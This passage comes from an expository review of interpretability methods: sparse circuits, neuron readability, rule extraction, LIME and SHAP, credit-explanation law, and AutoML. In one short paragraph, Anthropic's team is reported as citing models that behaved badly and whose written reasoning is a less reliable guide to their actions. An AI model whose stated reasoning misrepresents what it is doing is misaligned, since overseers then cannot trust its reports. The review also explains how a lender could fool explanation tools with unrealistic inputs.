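In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes going further as a challenge.

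The work also takes a lot of human and computer time. For each model and task, the group ran the pruning program 256 times to tune its settings. A researcher then needed about a day to read each circuit. The group read three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

Several groups have looked for methods that need less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of channels. When they changed the quote classifier in the sparse model and carried the change across to the dense model, it became much more likely to output the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line should end in a colon. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits a dense model's weight matrices into sparse parts instead of using a second model. *Sparse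 Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once, and reports compact circuits and neurons that mostly have one meaning.

### Circuits that pruning invents

A small circuit with a low loss may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. Drori then ran the pruning program on the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a phrase such as "when Leo ran," and "when" after the same phrase with a girl's name. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". No model would have learned the nonsense rule from stories, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

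Nodes can also change their meaning when the program removes their neighbours. One node was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the pruned circuit.

The most worrying result concerns sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, where a circuit can find the right pronoun from either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The original model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it must have been relying mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced a circuit that uses the second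 name instead, which is nearly always wrong when the genders match.

The election rule sets disagreed about new cases in much the same way. Here, though, the original model is available, so anyone can settle the disagreement by testing it on more sentences.

Drori's test was harsher on the method than the original paper's because it set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages would have been more faithful but required about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The results are evidence against the pruning program, not against sparse training. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that replacing nodes with their averages is too weak a test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, and in their early experiments this was much harder for circuits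 to pass.

### Conditions for single weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) comes closest to finding if-then rules in these models. It examines when each weight matters across all kinds of text, not just in one task. A program removes a weight, finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short Python condition that covers them.

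To test a condition, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the condition holds. This must undo at least 75% of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere. Keeping the weight only where the condition does not hold must undo at most 25%. The condition can't apply to more than half of all tokens, which excludes conditions that are nearly always true. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the condition was that the current token is "import" or "from", and all the damage came from those tokens.

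The program then repeated the test on ten batches of new text. These are the shares of non-zero weights whose conditions held up reliably:

| Model | Training text | Weights with a reliable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense (Pythia-70m) | General text | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights still have no reliable condition. Some of these weights may have a meaning that the conditions can't express, since nearly all the conditions depend only on one token or its immediate neighbours. A condition is also only the "if" half of a rule, because it specifies when a weight matters but not what the weight then does.

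The method removes one obstacle the Krasnoyarsk group faced, which was having to name neurons by hand. A language model proposes up to 100 conditions for each weight, and a program checks them.

### Whether one neuron has one meaning

Sparse training would be less necessary if the neurons of ordinary language models were already readable, but for several years most researchers thought they were not. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons and trained a second network, called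 a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate "poles". It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

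The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one idea that has grown, but acknowledges that a stricter judge might count two or three, and warns against treating the figure as precise.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) largely agree in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic that November, but they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about password-cracking software and to a seemingly unrelated one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John",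 for the program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

This neuron, written as rules, has two unrelated conditions and one conclusion. Shone and Dunlap's figure therefore supports naming neurons by what they do, but it doesn't mean one short condition predicts when a neuron will fire. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact.

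*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested the conditions more directly. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied in another Qwen model. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most neurons hardly matter at any one moment.

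The remaining few per cent can still be a very large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models of different sizes. For each token, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000. The largest had to keep only 21.5%, but that was about 286,000 because it has far more neurons. The post does not test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

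The evidence now favours naming neurons one by one, which software can do. For a single narrow behaviour, the list may be short enough to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. But 286,000 neurons are involved in processing one token, so even a perfect set of names would not give a person an explanation they could follow.

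### How circuits differ from rules

The quotation-mark circuit can be written as the rule "if a double mark opened the string, close it with a double mark; otherwise use a single one." Gao and colleagues already knew this rule because they wrote the task, but they learned how the model follows it. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules and the Krasnoyarsk election rules were meant to help people understand DNA and elections. Researchers use a circuit to understand the model itself, so fidelity to the model matters more than accuracy. The bracket circuit, for example, is useful because it reproduces the model's mistakes.

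A circuit also covers only one task. The rules read off a fully pruned Krasnoyarsk network explain every answer it can give, while the three circuits the OpenAI group read by hand leave nearly everything else the models do with Python unexplained.

Finally, a circuit keeps its continuous weights and outputs, which can carry information that a yes-or-no condition would lose. One node in the bracket task, for example, has three output levels, for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Gao and colleagues tried replacing the output of every node in their circuits with a step function. This often worked, but the results were noisy. For a model of a given size, it generally worked better with more non-zero weights, but having more of them also made the circuits larger. Pruning and binarisation therefore conflict here, much as they did in the small networks that González and colleagues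 retrained.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to break models down fully into parts that people can understand, but over the past year has turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says the team changed direction because models have behaved badly in ways that need investigating now, and because their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

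## Tools that explain a network from its inputs and outputs

Finding a circuit in a network or pruning it requires access to its weights, which many people who need an explanation don't have. For example, a bank that buys its credit model from a supplier may only be able to send in applicants' details and record the answers. The pedagogical methods need only these inputs and outputs, and the best-known tools for explaining models today are based on the same idea.

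### TREPAN's invented patients

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree to imitate a network. An ordinary tree program such as C4.5 divides its training examples into ever smaller groups, so it must choose its lower tests from very few examples. Halving a set of 303 heart patients four times, for instance, leaves about 19 in each group. TREPAN can generate additional, artificial patients and use the network to label them.

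1. The program runs the training examples through the network and records its answers, which replace the correct ones.
2. It picks the branch of the tree where another test could raise fidelity most, by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those that the tree gets wrong about the network. A branch with 10% of the inputs and 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so it comes before one with 40% of the inputs and 90% fidelity, which scores 0.04.
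3. It invents inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to that branch, until it has at least 1,000 cases, real and invented.
4. It finds the best single test and tries to extend it into an M-of-N test, one condition at a time. From "at least two of A, B and C" it can move to "at least two of A, B, C and D" or "at least three of A, B, C and D".
5. It leaves a branch alone once it is 95% confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs there. The whole tree can have at most 15 tests.

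Craven and Shavlik tried this on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 neurons. The percentages below are for examples held back from training.

| Task | Examples | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Conditions, TREPAN | Conditions, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 20.8 | 17.5 |
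| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. Most of the gain seems to have come from using the network to label extra cases. The M-of-N tests can't be the whole reason, because ID2-of-3, which learns trees with such tests directly from the data, reached only 74.6% on heart disease and used more than twice as many conditions as TREPAN.

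The tree's fidelity is less reassuring, since on promoters it disagreed with the network on one sequence in seven. That is a lot if the purpose is to explain the network's answers. Craven and Shavlik accept that some networks need very large trees for high fidelity, and included the size limit so that users could choose a readable tree over a faithful one.

TREPAN's invented inputs can also be unrealistic, because it copies how often each value occurs in the training data but not which values occur together. It might invent a 30-year-old with the arteries of a typical 75-year-old, and the tree then has to fit the network's answers about such patients.

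TREPAN avoided the retraining and the naming of hidden neurons that slowed the Krasnoyarsk procedure. *Single Tree Approximation* describes a later extension of TREPAN meant to produce more compact trees. It also describes another program that uses an evolutionary search to imitate a group of networks with a single tree.

### LIME and the single prediction

TREPAN's tree has to cover every input the network might receive. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) notes that people had long called a model interpretable if they could summarise its behaviour as a whole, while the newer methods summarise its behaviour for a single prediction. Explaining one prediction is much easier, because a network that takes thousands of rules to describe in full may have refused a particular applicant for two simple reasons.

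Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the output of the model being explained for each copy, and fits a simple model to those outputs. According to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), the simple model is usually a weighted sum with few terms, and the features with the largest weights, or feature scores, count as important.

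*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) retells a well-known example in which a model made of 500 decision trees sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 92.4% accuracy on test data. LIME removed words from a post and measured how the model's probabilities changed. The resulting list of scored words showed that the model relied on quirks of that collection and would fail on other writing about the same subjects, which the test accuracy had not revealed. Finding this fault did not require the model's full rules.

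But a weighted sum can't express every rule. If a lender refuses only people who have both a low income and high debts, and LIME counts the four possible combinations equally, the best-fitting sum gives each condition a weight of 0.5. If the lender instead refuses people who meet at least one of the conditions, the best-fitting weights are the same. Only the constant term differs, and a chart of feature scores normally leaves that out.

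### Shapley values for two lenders

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which also gives each input one score per prediction. They showed that LIME and several other methods belong to one family, only one member of which has a certain set of desirable properties. SHAP's scores are based on Lloyd Shapley's method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally.

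Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set S keep this person's values and the others vary as they do in the population. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In words: reveal the person's values one at a time, note how much the average moves when input i is revealed, and take the mean over all possible orders. With two inputs there are only two orders, so each counts for half.

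Suppose two hypothetical lenders each assess an applicant with a low income and high debts, and an output of 1 means a refusal. At the first lender, 80% of applicants have a low income and 80% have high debts. At the second, both figures are 40%. Low income and high debts are independent of each other.

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses applicants with | both signs | either sign |
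| Average output, nothing revealed | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| One sign revealed | 0.80 | 1 |
| Both signs revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Score for low income | ½(0.16 + 0.20) = 0.18 | ½(0.36 + 0) = 0.18 |
| Score for high debts | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The scores add up to 1, as they should (0.64 + 0.18 + 0.18). They are the same for both lenders even though the rules differ, so they show which inputs mattered but not the rule that connects them. At the first lender, the applicant could get the loan by paying off the debts. At the second, the applicant would also need a higher income.

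Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Thirty inputs form over a billion sets, the same exponential growth that made it hard to search for rules in the 1990s. An older version of the method required training a new model for each set. *An unexpected unity* explains that treating the output as an average lets researchers keep one trained model and estimate the scores quickly, without working through every set.

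### Why scores were easier to adopt than trees

A programmer can get LIME or SHAP scores for a finished model with about one function call. Neither method changes the model, so it keeps its accuracy and needs no retraining. Google and Amazon both include Shapley-based scores in their cloud machine-learning services, some of which also build the model.

TREPAN had most of these advantages twenty years earlier, so they can't fully explain the difference. But its explanations weren't guaranteed to be short. A tree for a complicated model is either long or unfaithful, whereas a network with thirty inputs always gets thirty scores, however many layers it has. Users can sort the scores and read the top five. They don't have to decide how much fidelity to give up, and the chart doesn't show how much the scores leave out.

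Variation between runs didn't prevent people from adopting LIME either. LIME alters copies of the input at random, so a second run can produce different scores for the same prediction, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* warns that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty. If unstable explanations alone put people off, the instability should have hurt LIME as much as it hurt the eight election rule sets.

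### When the score points to the wrong input

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for some models, even exactly calculated Shapley scores rank an input that is irrelevant to a prediction above one that is relevant.

Their standard of relevance is close to the old subset search for rules. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's answer, where minimal means that no input can be removed without losing the guarantee. Logicians call such a set an abductive explanation.

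An invented model with two inputs shows the problem. It assigns loan applicants to interest bands from 0 (the lowest rate) to 4 (the highest). Applicants with a guarantor go into band 1. Without a guarantor, existing customers go into band 0 and new customers into band 4. Half of all applicants have a guarantor and, independently, half are existing customers.

Consider an existing customer who has a guarantor and is therefore in band 1.

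| Revealed | Average band |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| Has a guarantor | 1.0 |
| Is an existing customer | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Revealing the guarantor moves the average by −0.5 if it comes first and by +0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0. Revealing that the person is an existing customer moves the average by −1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, for a score of −0.5. A chart would therefore present customer status as the entire reason for the result. Yet having a guarantor determines the band regardless of customer status. The score of 0 also doesn't show that this borrower would pay less without the guarantor.

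A Shapley value measures how much each fact shifts the expected result when the other facts may still be unknown, so a defender of SHAP can reply that the arithmetic is right. But most people would understand "the reason for your interest rate" to mean something else, and the tools are marketed as explaining results in that ordinary sense.

The proof shows that misleading scores are possible, but not how often they occur in practice, for example in credit models. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, write that such problems turned up rather frequently in models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They also found little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the values SHAP produces, which would be a second fault in the tool. But their experiments went through every possible function of a few inputs, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*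 (2023) acknowledges that this approach doesn't scale any further. Most of those functions would never come out of training on real data.

The critics have not given up on scores altogether. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* mentions proposals to combine Shapley values with abductive explanations, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) cites a later paper by Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, "Towards trustable SHAP scores". An abductive explanation is itself an if-then rule for one case, such as "if there is a guarantor, the band is 1". In this sense rule extraction has returned, one prediction at a time, but finding these rules in a large network still takes a great deal of computation.

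### Invented inputs as a loophole

Like TREPAN, LIME and many versions of SHAP depend on the model's outputs for inputs generated by the tool. A dishonest lender could exploit this to hide that its model rejects everyone from one district. The lender could add a check for combinations that hardly ever occur in real applications, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job, and make the model decide those cases on income alone. If most of the generated applicants trip the check, the tool will give income a high score and the district almost none, while the model still rejects real applicants from the district.

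Tools can reduce the risk by generating more realistic inputs, but it is hard to be sure from the outside that they have succeeded. Someone who could read the network's weights as rules would find the extra check. This advantage of opening the network matters most to an auditor who doesn't trust the model's owner.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME partly on human subjects, whose tasks included deciding whether to trust a prediction, choosing between models and improving a bad one. Few of the rule-extraction papers tested their methods on people to this extent. But most of these tasks are jobs for someone who builds models. Showing that scores help people spot a bad text classifier doesn't establish that they help a doctor make a better diagnosis or a lender make a fairer loan decision.

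### What American lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the principal reasons and adds that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

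This is almost a description of feature scores. One method the CFPB accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If each factor earns its own points and the factors are independent, that difference equals the factor's Shapley value. For example, an applicant who gets 20 points for income, when the average is 50, has a Shapley value of −30 for income. SHAP extends this calculation to models that have no separate points for each factor.

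Both invented lenders could therefore meet the requirement by sending the same notice, "income; debts", but neither applicant would learn whether improving only one of the two was enough. The interest-band model would be more of a problem if it decided on loans instead of rates. A notice based on its Shapley scores could then name a factor that made no difference to the applicant and omit the one that did, and the interpretation forbids leaving out any principal reason.

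In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that using a "black-box" model did not excuse them from giving precise reasons for a refusal, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* reports. The bureau withdrew that circular and another on the same subject on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty itself remained in Regulation B. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026. The main changes that Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not this duty.

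### What European law requires

European law goes further. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too low. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on February 27, 2025.

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court suggested telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result. It held that simply handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which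 then decides how much the person may see.

Feature scores cover the first half of this, which data the company used, but they do badly on the second half. The two lenders have equal scores, yet different changes would have reversed their decisions. A rule like this one answers the court's question directly: "We refused you because your income was below €1,500 and your debts were above €10,000. We would have approved you if either figure had been on the other side of its limit." A list of 300 rules would probably fail for the same reason as the algorithm.

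Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system of a listed kind and affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude that this covers credit scoring. They also read the right as somewhat broader than the rules on automated decisions in the EU's data protection law, because it covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, even if a person is involved. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

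The right in Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed several parts of the Act, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date stayed the same except for provisions with their own dates, and the amending regulation did not change Article 86's date. It did postpone, to December 2, 2027, the sections that decide which of the listed systems count as high-risk and what their makers must do. Wendehorst and Dorffner, who wrote before the change, say that Article 86 presupposes a high-risk system. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until the classification rules apply, and an applicant could answer that the legislators left its date alone on purpose.

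Feature scores suit an American refusal notice better, provided the lender checks that they identify the factors that decided the case. A short rule about the individual decision suits the European duties better. A lender can get such a rule without extracting rules from the whole network, by changing the applicant's income or debts, running the model again and reporting which changes reverse the decision.

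A rule taken from a surrogate tree is riskier, because the court requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. If the tree matched the model only as well as TREPAN's did on the promoters data, it would disagree with the model on one applicant in seven. A lender avoids that risk if it uses the readable rules to make its decisions.

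## Automated modelling software

Many organisations want good predictions more than readable rules. For thirty years, software companies have sold programs that build predictive models with little expert help, an approach now called automated machine learning, or AutoML. There is little evidence for the "one-button" claim that these products displaced rule extraction, though it sounds plausible.

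### Who makes the claim

Writers on rule extraction mostly attribute its decline to causes other than automated modelling software. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest a loss of interest in neural networks. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) attributes the limited use of rule-based models to poor accuracy, and adds that newer algorithms are more accurate. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) points to a lack of research on extracting rules from deep networks. Gorban and Mirkes don't blame easy-to-use commercial software either, though they had more reason than most to resent it.

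The software vendors did boast of displacing people, but they meant statistical programmers. In the late 1990s, a firm called MarketSwitch promised customers they could "fire their SAS programmers", according to *Automated Machine Learning* (2016), a short history by DataRobot, which sells such software. Those programmers built statistical models by hand in the SAS package, and probably few of them spent much time interpreting neural networks.

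Gorban' saw no threat in the market for neural software at the end of the 1990s. The essay on neuroinformatics treated the field partly as "a services sector", with finance as its main customer, followed by the military and medicine. By then tens or even hundreds of programs could recognise patterns. Gorban' ranked extracting knowledge from data as the most important advance of the decade in these services, and welcomed the spread of techniques that anyone with an ordinary education can master. Gorban' compared this spread to oriental martial arts becoming a western sport, and wrote "that is all right".

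Gorban' also argues in the essay that a network's plausible answer may be good enough for preliminary advice, with the "alchemistry of financial decisions" as the best example, but that many serious applications would not be possible without tools for verifying trained networks. The Krasnoyarsk group was automating parts of its own work as well. Its MultiNeuron program could search automatically for a minimal set of inputs, and the essay mentions automatic extraction of fuzzy rules as an alternative to reading a network by hand. If the market had developed as Gorban' hoped, one-button software would have included rule extraction.

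### From grid search to AI agents

Clementine, one of the earliest products, already offered readable rules. The British company Integral Solutions (ISL) launched it in June 1994, according to Khabaza (1999) in *The Story of Clementine*. The first version had only two kinds of algorithm, decision trees and neural networks, and was designed for a "low technical burden on the user", according to Packt's *IBM SPSS Modeler Cookbook*. Times Higher Education's *Mining the data-lode* explains that having both was attractive because networks could be very accurate but were opaque, while a rule learner produced something a person could read and check but coped less well with noisy data and numerical outcomes. Because the program included decision trees, a business that wanted rules could get them directly from its data. That, rather than the automation, would have reduced the demand for extracting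 rules from networks.

In the United States, DataRobot begins its history of automated modelling with Unica, whose Pattern Recognition Workbench of 1995 tuned neural networks by grid search. A grid search trains a network for every combination of listed settings and keeps the one that performs best on examples held back from training. Four network sizes, five learning rates and three stopping rules make 60 networks, which a computer can train unattended overnight. Unica's next product, Model 1, appeared in 1998 and automated the choice of model for four types of prediction.

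More independent sources confirm the outline. The publisher's page on InformIT for *Solving Data Mining Problems Through Pattern Recognition*, a textbook that came with a CD, lists "Using Automated Searches" in an appendix on the Workbench. Bekker (1998), in *Unica Annouces Enterprise Edition*, reported the release of Model 1 version 4.1 in October 1998. Its four modules covered who would respond to an offer, how customers divide into groups, how much a customer is worth and what else they might buy. Banks, retailers, insurers, telephone companies and some healthcare organisations used it.

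Users of these products had to do more than press one button. The textbook also has entries on what to do when backpropagation does not converge or gets stuck in a poor solution. In an August 2001 press release, carried by KDnuggets as *Unica receives US Patent for visualizing data mining results* (2001), Unica announced a patent on a display that let users watch many models while the program built them. The display helped users see how well the best models predicted, rather than why they made a particular prediction.

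Sales of the early products are poorly documented. According to DataRobot's history, MarketSwitch and another firm, KXEN, "made little headway" against conventional methods because they offered too few algorithms and alienated the analysts who might have promoted them. DataRobot had an interest in belittling its predecessors, but the estimated $40 million that SAP paid for KXEN in 2013 doesn't suggest that its product had dominated the market. Unica lasted until 2010, when IBM bought it for about $480 million, and by then its main business was marketing software. Newline's *Automated Machine Learning as it is* wrongly claims that Unica too was soon forced to sell.

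A second wave began in 2010, when SAS introduced Rapid Modeler. DataRobot was founded in 2012. In 2013 researchers in Canada and Germany released Auto-WEKA, a free program that chooses among 39 learning algorithms and their settings. It uses earlier results to predict which combination is worth trying next, so it needs far fewer trials than a full grid search. Some of the algorithms produce readable trees or rules, but Auto-WEKA picks a readable model only when it has the lowest error. H2O.ai added automated modelling to its open-source platform in 2017, and Google launched Cloud AutoML in January 2018, beginning with image recognition.

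AI agents have since taken over more of the work, including writing the code. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 75 past Kaggle data-science competitions in OpenAI's *MLE-bench*. The best agent did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. In 2025 Google's agent MLE-STAR won medals in roughly 63% of a smaller and easier selection of the same competitions. A user can also ask an agent for a readable model or for the code of an old rule-extraction method, so the lack of working code that hampered Zilke in 2015 is much less of an obstacle.

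### What the user has to do

The labour saved is real. DataRobot describes how a user works with SAS Rapid Modeler, and the table sets this beside the Krasnoyarsk procedure.

| Stage | Rapid Modeler | Pruning and naming by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Specify the data and the measure to predict | Specify the same, and choose the size of the network |
| Controlling the method | Pick "basic", "intermediate" or "advanced" | Choose which pruning operations to apply, and in what order |
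| While the computer works | Nothing: the software handles outliers and missing values, selects features and compares models | Check the pruned network, and start again with a larger one if it can't be simplified enough |
| Afterwards | Use the predictions | Name every hidden neuron, write out the rules and check them |

Automated modelling software can produce a risk score in three clicks, but that saves no time for someone who needs to know why a patient is at risk. Pruning by hand produces rules, so it is fairer to compare it with another method that does the same. In the mushroom and thyroid tests, the SSV decision tree automatically found rules that were as good or nearly as good.

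DataRobot's sales pitch is that automation leaves analysts more time for "understanding the business problem and explaining results". This is as plausible as the opposite view. Software that makes unreadable models easy to build may discourage people from trying to understand them, or it may produce many more models that somebody has to explain.

### Testing the claim against the dates

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the decline of interest in rule extraction to the years after the 1990s. The best-known automated modelling products, from DataRobot, H2O and Google, came too late to cause it. They entered the market after the decline had begun and spread while interest was recovering. Only Clementine and the products of Unica, MarketSwitch and KXEN were early enough to have caused it.

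Their customers were mostly different, too. A marketing department that bought Model 1 to decide whom to write to had probably never considered pruning a network. The rule-extraction papers dealt with DNA, mushrooms, elections and medical diagnosis. Unica's customers included healthcare organisations, so there was some overlap, but its extent is unknown.

The publication counts are also weaker evidence of use than they seem, because the review includes only papers that present a method and excludes those that merely apply one. A hospital still using a 1996 method in 2005 would not appear in it. The review covers 89 papers between 1988 and 2023, or about two and a half a year, so a few research groups changing subject could produce a visible dip.

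Mirkes counted papers by keyword. The number of papers mentioning neural networks eventually fell, which Mirkes attributes to the main methods having matured, but the number that also mention pruning kept rising. Most of these pruning papers are about making networks smaller or faster, so their number doesn't measure work on rule extraction. It does show that researchers kept pruning networks, though most of them had long since stopped trying to read the result or had never tried.

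| Evidence | What it documents | What a supporter of the claim has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | SAP bought KXEN for an estimated $40 million | That its customers would otherwise have extracted rules |
| Survey | In a KDnuggets poll, 51% expected software to do expert-level data science within ten years | That people who expected this gave up interpreting networks |
| Publication counts | Fewer new rule-extraction methods after the 1990s | That commercial software was the reason |

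The poll figure comes second-hand from Newline, and it concerns what readers expected, not what they did.

Commercial demand for predictions may still have drawn students, jobs and grants away from interpretation, even if no customer ever chose between the two. This weaker claim is harder to dismiss, and testimony from researchers who left the field or records of grant applications that funders rejected could support it. The timing alone is not enough, because much else changed in machine learning during the thirty years in which automated software spread and rule extraction declined.

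### Other models for small tables

Neural networks lost their lead on small tables of data, where rules are easiest to extract. *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) tested ten kinds of model on 11 yes-or-no problems. Boosted trees did best overall once their probabilities had been corrected, with random forests close behind and neural networks lower down. A boosted model grows its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. With hundreds of trees, the model is no more readable than a neural network.

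Tree-based models kept their advantage over neural networks on tabular data. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared the two on 45 datasets, mostly of about 10,000 examples, and the tree-based models stayed ahead even after extensive tuning of the networks. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) looked at 176 datasets and found that on many of them the difference was negligible, or smaller than the gain from lightly tuning the trees. Either way, someone with a table of patients had little reason to train a network from which rules could be extracted.

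Random forests and gradient boosting both appeared around 2000, so their timing fits the decline better than AutoML's does. People who switched to them did not get readable models, though, so the switch explains a loss of interest in networks as a source of rules, but not any loss of interest in rules.

Neural networks are again the most accurate method for small tables, but in a very different form. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. The user supplies a table of solved cases together with the new ones, and the network fills in the missing answers in a single step, with no further training. In 2.8 seconds it classified more accurately than a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours.

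With default settings, TabPFN's average score was 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees. The gap looks larger than it is, because the scale gives 1 to the best method on each dataset and 0 to the worst, however close their results. The 2025 version handles up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, enough for the mushroom, thyroid, promoter and election datasets. Its successor, TabPFN-2.5, released that November, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. In its developers' tests, it beat XGBoost on every small or medium-sized classification dataset, with both on default settings.

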